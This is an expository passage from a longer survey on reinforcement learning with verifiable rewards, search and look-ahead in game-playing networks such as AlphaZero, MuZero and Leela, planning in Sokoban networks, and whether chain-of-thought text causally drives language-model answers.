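The model also changes between rounds, so it can start to sample right answers to problems that were once too hard. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured the distance from a recent copy and set no fixed limit on how far R1-Zero could move from the original base model.

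The largest departure from the formula arises because a network uses the same weights for every problem. The formula treats each problem separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting the others. R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so most of its improvement on any given question must have come from training on different ones. Training on other problems can therefore raise the success rate on a problem for which the base model never sampled a right answer, which the formula rules out.

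Verifiable rewards can also narrow the range of correct answers a model gives. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three symbols in a row, each 0, 1 or 2, with a verifier that accepted the result if the first symbol matched the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The trained model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it had no access to the first symbol when choosing the last. At *b* = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could write by repeating the previous symbol, and at *b* = 0.1 it put nearly all of it on 000. The filtered base model would have given about 49% to the other six passing sequences. Large language models don't have this limitation, and researchers disagree about how much range they lose and whether RLVR adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

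Developers can also change what training rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It finds that the best policy is the same kind of reweighting, with a penalty that adapts to each problem and is weaker on hard ones. With *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.25, the paper's equation raises a base success rate of 0.01 to 0.45, compared with 0.36 under the ordinary objective. It raises a base rate of 0.10 to only 0.65, compared with 0.86 under the ordinary objective.

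### Practice in 2026

Several developers' reports from 2026 describe RLVR as a routine stage of training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first on examples and then through RLVR with a variant of GRPO. The developers chose RLVR because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their data, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the signal. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making the task verifiable if at all possible, and falling back on learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness.

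Checking a model's work can require a lot of engineering. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes infrastructure that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment for a model to work in. Kuaishou trained separate specialists for five areas, including web development and command-line work, and then combined them into one model. DeepSeek followed a similar sequence for its V4 models, training specialists with examples and GRPO before merging them. Both companies merged their specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would have given each token. At that stage the verifiers affect the combined model only indirectly, through the specialists.

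RLVR is also used for tasks that require more than a single answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards to train a model to use tools. It also describes training the model to divide a large task among copies of itself acting as sub-agents, with the copies' weights fixed so that only the coordinator learned.

### After the verifier leaves

When a language model trained with a verifier is run alone, nothing checks its answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification. Training called the verifier about 200,000 times. The average reward on problems held out of training rose sharply to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. Later in the run, the model got worse on those problems while it kept improving on its training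 problems. Programs written by the finished model are unverified unless the user or the developer runs Dafny on them.

The formula implies the same even for ideal training. For any penalty above zero, wrong answers keep some probability, and in the example with *b* = 0.25 they make up 14% of the model's answers. A sound verifier run on those answers would reject every wrong one. The trained model succeeds more often than the base model, but it has no step at which it must reject a wrong answer.

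## How much of the rules and the search have game-playing networks absorbed?

Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that depended on fewer and fewer components outside the network. The programs first stopped using human games and simulated playouts, then most of the rules, but they all kept the search. Because the search is a separate program, researchers can switch it off and let the network choose moves alone. The drop in playing strength shows how much the search still contributed.

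### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its policy network first learned to predict human moves, from what DeepMind (2017) described as thousands of amateur and professional games, and then improved through reinforcement learning. During a match, a Monte Carlo tree search used the rules to work out where each move led. The search evaluated positions by combining the value network's estimate with the results of rollouts, in which a fast, simple policy played the game to its end.

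AlphaGo Zero used no human games or rollouts, but Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that people still gave it. The search used the rules to list the legal moves, compute the position after each one and score finished games. The network's input had the shape of the board, and the training relied on the rules of Go staying the same when a position is rotated or reflected. The program dropped a heuristic that all its predecessors had used to avoid filling in their own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive).

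Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaZero left the same components outside the network for chess, shogi and Go.

### MuZero learns its own simulator

The next component to go was the simulator inside the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which replaces it with learned functions. MuZero has three:

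- The representation function *h* turns the recent positions into a hidden state, an array of numbers: *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a move, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state: *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
- The prediction function *f* outputs move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: **p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ).

The search starts from *s*⁰. AlphaZero's search applies the rules to find the position after a move, but MuZero's search calls *g* instead, then *f* to evaluate the result.

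All three functions train together on stored games. Suppose the training program picks the position after move 40 of a game of Go. It encodes that position with *h*, then feeds *g* the moves that the players actually made, from move 41 to move 45. This produces six hidden states, and *f* makes a prediction from each. For board games, the loss is

*l* = Σₖ [(*z*ₜ₊ₖ − *v*ᵏ)² − Σₐ πₜ₊ₖ(*a*) ln *p*ᵏ(*a*)] + *c*‖θ‖²,

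where *k* runs from 0 to 5. As in AlphaGo Zero, *z* is the result of the game and π is the search's visit shares, but both now come from the position that the game really reached *k* moves later. In Atari video games, which award points during play, a further term compares the predicted rewards with the real ones.

The loss never compares a hidden state with a board, so *s*¹ need not record where the stones are after move 41, as long as *f* can predict good moves and the winner from it. *g* also never trains on an illegal move, because the stored games contain none. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the network quickly learned to give illegal moves almost no probability.

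Some of the rules stayed outside the network. The real game supplied the list of legal moves in the current position, and the search considered only those moves at its root, the position where it starts. Deeper in the tree, it had no such list. It also had no signal that a simulated game was over, so it could continue past the end, where the network had learned to keep predicting the same result. The real game carried out the chosen moves and determined who had won, which supplied every *z* in the loss. People also chose the network's input. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

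| Program | Human games in training | Rollouts | Rules available to the search | Search during play | Real game supplies results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | all | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | no | all | yes | yes |
| AlphaZero | no | no | all | yes | yes |
| MuZero | no | no | legal moves at the root | yes | yes |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its search did about as well as one that used the true rules when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero is still a hybrid system because it always plays using a hand-written search program, but its simulator is almost entirely in the weights.

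### Where the learned simulator fails

An exact simulator predicts the result of every move correctly, including moves that no sensible player would make. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same is true of MuZero's learned model. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a given series of actions, they separately added up the rewards from the real environment and the rewards the model predicted, discounting later rewards in both sums. They defined the model's error as the difference between the two totals.

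The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with the length of the series, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. The model's evaluations were less accurate for series of actions the agent was less likely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, since a search cannot find a better policy if the model doesn't score it higher.

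To see how much this matters, He and colleagues ran searches with the learned model and with the true one. They replaced the value network with random rollouts so that its estimates could not hide the model's mistakes. In some searches they also removed the policy prior, the network's move probabilities that normally guide the search. Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse than search in the true model in the pole task. With the prior, search in the learned model improved on the network's choices without search in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than it would have with the true model. In Breakout it did not improve on them.

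Besides saving time, the prior reduced prediction errors in the pole task by directing searches towards actions that resembled the training data. The prior also guided MuZero's search in Go, which may explain how that search could keep pace with one that used the true rules. Neither study tried an unguided search in a board game, so it remains unclear how good MuZero's model of Go is away from plausible moves. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) provides some evidence in the model's favour, reporting that the hidden states were better in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) than in three Atari games, and that planning could correct the model's inaccuracies. However, those networks were also trained to reconstruct the board from the hidden state, which the original MuZero was not.

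### Switching off the search

Elo ratings make it possible to say how much strength a program loses without its search. If one player is rated *d* points above another, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the rating formula predicts that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. Training had made the network alone about as strong as an entire hybrid system from two years earlier, and the new search added another 2,130 points.

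The loss from removing search is much smaller in some video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero with different amounts of search on 57 Atari games. It played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and stopped improving at about 100 simulations. They suggest that "the raw policy has learned to internalise the benefits of search". In Go, longer searches continued to improve play a great deal. Errors in MuZero's learned model of the games may also have contributed to the Atari plateau, so a small gain from search doesn't by itself show that the network has absorbed everything a search could find.

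For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared several networks with and without search in one tournament. They also trained networks of their own by distilling Stockfish 16, a conventional search engine. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. The researchers converted its scores, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into winning chances with the formula

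win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × score)),

so an advantage of one pawn becomes about 59%. The network, a transformer with 270 million parameters in its largest version, learned to predict which of 128 bands each move's winning chance fell into. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value. Very few of the middlegame positions it meets have appeared in its training data, so memory alone can't account for its play.

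| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer distilled from Stockfish | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. In the right-hand column, both programs ran 400 simulations per move. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's policy network would score about 2% against AlphaZero with search, Leela's about 4% against Leela with search, and the transformer about 9% against its teacher, Stockfish. These figures depend on the search chosen for comparison. When Stockfish spent roughly the same total time searching the whole position instead of dividing it equally among the moves, its rating rose to 2935 and the transformer's deficit grew from 412 points to 636.

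A network that plays without search may still need outside help. A value network relies on an external implementation of the rules to determine which moves are legal and, if it evaluates positions, where those moves lead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) therefore counts this as a search of depth one. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was also not given the history of the game, so they added a program to check whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Every forced checkmate had the same label of 100%, so the network could play aimlessly in won positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

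The same transformer achieved a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, an online chess site. That rating can't be compared with the 2711 of its teacher, Stockfish, because an Elo rating only describes results within a particular pool of players. In the tournament that included both, the transformer was 412 points weaker. The researchers set the tournament scale by the transformer's rating of 2299 against other programs on Lichess, where people and programs seldom play each other. Ruoss and colleagues offer two further explanations for its higher rating against people. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and benefit from the transformer's aimless moves, and programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

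### Search outside the model and search in its text

A language model can do the work of a game simulator in readable form. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on game records with evaluations from game engines. Given a chess position and a move, the model writes out the next position, the legal moves and their estimated values. These predictions can be checked directly against the rules, unlike MuZero's hidden states. On positions from Lichess puzzles, the model's chosen move was legal 99.9% of the time and its updated position was almost always correct. On randomly generated boards unlike any that arise in normal play, both figures were 99.6%.

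For external search, the researchers connected this model to a Monte Carlo tree search that used no chess engine. The model supplied the positions, legal moves and evaluations, and the search program discarded any branch where the model's output had the wrong format. The program could not detect correctly formatted output that was wrong about chess. The rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings come from a scale based on Stockfish's published ratings, so, like the 2895, they are not comparable with the tournament ratings above. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was rated 2926 on the same scale.

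Adding 100 search simulations to the same simple way of reading the model's estimates gained 118 points in chess, 171 in Hex and 244 in Connect Four. In Hex, an outside engine still had to supply the rules because the researchers had not trained the model well enough to track the board.

Internal search, in which the model writes out the tree itself, removes the search program too. The researchers built the training trees with Stockfish's evaluations, so an outside search was still the source of the skill. In one example, the model first preferred a quiet move, but found the only winning move, a capture, after writing out its three best lines one step further. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it could write a larger tree.

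The largest trees in these tests followed four moves at each of two levels, giving 20 positions after the starting one, far fewer than 2,000 simulations. Schultz and colleagues also stopped these games once either side had a decisive advantage, because the model hadn't learned from its training trees how to finish won games. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a useful search in text, but not that such a search can match a large external one. The model also had no ordinary language to reason in. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

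The two chess models also differ in strength at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row. In the tournaments run by Schultz and colleagues, they were almost equal at standard chess, but the language model, which had trained on Chess960, was 70 points stronger at the variant. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a much larger weakness in the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which fell close to amateur level. This is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where the transformer outperformed a Stockfish setting rated 2788 at standard chess.

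### Chess without search in 2026

Networks that play without search have improved since the 2024 comparison, but the strongest engines still use search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer designed for chess and trained on Leela's data. Its policy network alone was rated 2374, compared with 2096 for an older Leela policy network in the same tests, and used less computation per move. Using the new network to evaluate the position after every legal move raised the rating to 2466 but took 20 times as much computation.

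Claims that such networks play at grandmaster level rest on limited evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 policy network won 5–0 against a person rated above 2100. If there were no draws, a player rated 2400, below the usual grandmaster standard, would win five games in a row against a 2100-rated opponent about 44% of the time. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master". They point out that the other results against people come from fast online games, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls used in classical chess.

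Their own experiment addressed a weakness in how these networks learn. Leela's policy network imitates the visit counts of a search, which are an imperfect guide for a network that plays without search. A search may visit a move many times to examine it, but a network playing alone must choose one move. The training games also came from players that used search, and a network playing alone makes different mistakes, so it reaches positions that its training data may not cover.

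Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the Chessformer network further on games that it played against itself without search. Such training can make a network abandon good alternatives too early. To prevent this, they added the penalty

Σₐ π₀(*a*) ln(π₀(*a*)/π(*a*)),

where π₀ is the original network and π the one in training. This is the KL divergence from RLVR with the two models exchanged, which changes what it discourages. Suppose the original network gives two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The RLVR version of the penalty is about 0.46, and it can't exceed 0.51 however unlikely the second move becomes. The version used here is already about 1.18 and grows without limit as the second move's probability approaches zero.

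After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in games. High puzzle scores can therefore overstate how much of a search's ability a network has absorbed. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, for instance, the distilled transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher.

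Most of the puzzles that the network newly solved had been near misses. In 71% of the original network's failures, the correct move had been its second choice, and the extra training often moved that move into first place. The training recovered no solution that the original network had given less than about a 5% probability.

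## Do trained networks look ahead and search internally?

When a chess network finds a winning sacrifice without a search program, it may be drawing on a huge number of judgements about good moves that it stored during training, one of which fits the position. Or it may have learned to do a kind of search internally, working out the opponent's reply and the move after that. Either would produce good moves, so researchers can't tell which is happening from playing strength. They look instead at activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

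### Three tests on Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, run without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them all at every layer. A move's final score depends only on the activations for the squares the piece leaves and lands on.

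In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before the knight has moved, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information. They guessed that the information would be in the activations for h4.

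Activation patching tests whether a network's choice of move depends on particular activations. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move becomes less probable, the original activations contained something the network needed, though patching does not reveal what it was.

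Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. In a transformer, the natural target is an attention head. Each head moves information between squares and has one weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. Setting one of these weights to zero blocks one route between squares. A large effect shows that the route matters, but a small effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because other heads may carry the same information.

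Probing relies on classifiers like those Emami and colleagues trained on language-model planners. A classifier can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The classifier might also be computing the information itself, so researchers compare it with one trained on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. All three tests pointed to look-ahead:

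- Patching the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.
- One attention head often carried information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one weight had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together did much less.
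- A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a random network.

The network also has heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the second move was a rook move, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square usually did a lot of damage, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This suggests that the network computes what the rook would attack from that square, which is part of what a simulator does.

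Jenner and colleagues chose these puzzles because they seemed to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play, whereas a search compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Patching the landing square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two.

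Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves. The fourth is seven moves deep, counting both sides' moves. The traces were weak at that distance, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The results of Miłosz and colleagues are consistent with look-ahead of limited depth. The larger Leela network they used found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. A network that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers, whereas a search algorithm like MCTS can keep searching for as long as it has time.

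### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks studied use a design called DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps a memory between actions. They learned from the game's rewards alone, with no search program and no built-in model of the rules.

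Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

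They then changed the network's plans in levels built with a short and a long route, adding the probes' directions to the activations to mark the long route as the plan. At the last layer, this made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans therefore influence what the network does, which probing alone could not have shown.

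*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the procedure from the weights of another DRC network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids the size of the board, called channels, and 59 of them hold planned paths. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

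The network builds paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can form. If two plans for the same square conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The weights that extend a path encode where a push moves a box, so they are part of a simulator that the network learned without being trained to predict positions. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level.

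Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well, because each push affects only neighbouring squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other type of network and one other game, though they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

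### Right moves that the network overrides

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, using a logit lens, which switches off the later layers and reads a move from the activations so far. Moves read halfway through the network earned a rating of just over 1,000, compared with 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 at the output.

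In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at a middle layer but not at its output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 such positions, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a position only if the full network could play the rest of the winning line, giving each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these positions, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. In 97.0%, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

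The look-ahead was intact. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and probes read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had cut still mattered. Cutting it had more effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of the positions. The right move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of the positions, so most of the overriding happened in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

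To find out what was overriding the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish to score the moves each layer favoured. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers then added a fixed direction, calculated from ordinary games, to the network's activations at layer 13 to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 positions.

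The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but steering does more than undo them. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering wasn't just restoring solutions from earlier layers. Puzzles reward aggression, and some of the improvement probably comes from making the network generally more aggressive.

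### Why a learned procedure need not control the output

Look-ahead is only one of many internal components that influence a network's score for a move. Suppose it adds 2 to the score of a sacrifice, while a general preference for safety adds 3 to the score of a quiet move, and nothing else separates the two. The network gives the sacrifice a probability of e²/(e² + e³), or about 27%, and plays the quiet move. The look-ahead worked and made the sacrifice more likely, but not likely enough to be played.

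Training allows this because it reduces the average loss over the training positions. If most sacrifices in those positions are bad, a preference against them helps far more often than it hurts. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the overridden positions, to check whether the targets would have favored the wrong move. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The positions had probably never come up in training, so nothing had corrected the preference there. Removing the last layer would lower the network's rating by about 600 points, so it is not a remedy.

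*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a position in which the larger Leela network makes a similar error. The network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. The paper traces the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that their extra training moved overridden solutions back to the top in this network.

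In a hybrid system, the outside component's result determines the output. Leela's engine plays the move its search visits most, and with enough search it finds many of the moves its network overrides. When training builds such a procedure into the weights, its result becomes one of several influences on the output, and no rule gives it priority.

### Searches written out as text

Language models can also learn to write a search down. A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It gives each place it could visit next a score,

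*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach it and *h* is an estimate of the steps remaining, and it always visits the place with the lowest score. A trace is a written record of these visits. Projects such as Searchformer and Stream of Search trained transformers on records of searches, so that the model writes a search of its own before giving an answer.

A program can check a trace separately from the answer. Suppose one square in a maze has a score of 3 + 4 = 7 and another has 2 + 6 = 8. A* has to visit the square with the lower score first, so a trace that goes to the second square instead is invalid. The final path may still be the shortest, because the model can write a good path even when the preceding steps don't follow the algorithm.

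Kambhampati and colleagues called invalid traces common in their 2025 paper. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in work from the same laboratory, a model trained only on correct traces still produced invalid ones, though only occasionally. In another of the laboratory's experiments, replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce performance on a formal reasoning task. In that case, at least, the model can't have been getting its answers by carrying out the algorithm in the text.

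The text might still help by giving the network more rounds of computation before it answers. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Dots contain no argument, but each one adds a round of computation.

### Does the reasoning text cause the answer?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much answers depend on the text and how RLVR changes this. They cut a chain of thought off after *k* tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded *p*ₖ, the probability of the answer it had originally given. With *T* tokens in the full text, the causal importance of the reasoning is

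CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer before it starts writing and stays there, CIR is zero. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the text and 90% for the second, each cut in the first half contributes about 0.37 (using natural logarithms) and CIR is about 0.18.

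The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model separately on 40 reasoning tasks. RLVR improved accuracy overall, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also asked another language model to work out the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. On 17 tasks, these two answers agreed less often after training, so the reasoning had become less sufficient on its own.

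On many of these tasks, the model didn't need the reasoning text. Where both measures ended low, models trained to answer directly did about as well as models trained to reason first. Where either measure ended high, the models trained to reason first did better by 18 percentage points. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The decline is also avoidable. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no causal importance and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before RLVR. With 64 examples, CIR ended at around 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and accuracy improved too. Adding CIR to the reward also made the reasoning more important, without any examples and with little effect on accuracy.

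Kambhampati told Quanta that reasoning text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. He said it makes the right answer easier to retrieve, and its meaning may be incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". He also dismissed well-known negative results from Apple as a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues give each side some support. They show that a model can learn to write reasoning it doesn't use, but also that its answers depend more on the reasoning in tasks where writing it improves accuracy. Today's strongest models solve problems much harder than these 40 tasks, so their answers probably depend more on the reasoning they write, though some steps in it could still be invalid. Outside researchers can't easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish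 their models' raw chains of thought.

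## Does verifier training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

A model that solves more problems after RLVR may have gained a new ability, or it may have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. They compare the models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the base model also solves a problem eventually, it could already solve that problem before training.

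### The pass@k test

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
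|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.994. The trained model scores four times as high on the first attempt, but it never solves B, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes the trained model at nine attempts.

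### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at small *k*, but the base models caught up and passed them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at *k* = 128. Over one full training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

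The choice of algorithm made little difference. Each of six reinforcement learning algorithms left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's did not close the gap at large *k* either. By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well above its base model across the range of *k*.

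Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model's reasoning ability sets an upper bound on the trained model's. The base model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this was checked on only two problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

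Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would answer a problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on this contest need not reflect any mathematical ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An eight-billion-parameter language model judged each chain of thought several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version when only the answer counted, as in the earlier study, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, where the base model could reach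 most answers by correct reasoning given enough attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The judge is a learned verifier and can make mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its rejections by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read the chains of thought for AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. In five of the six clear cases, they found at least one sound solution. Six problems are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that guessing explains only part of the base model's success.

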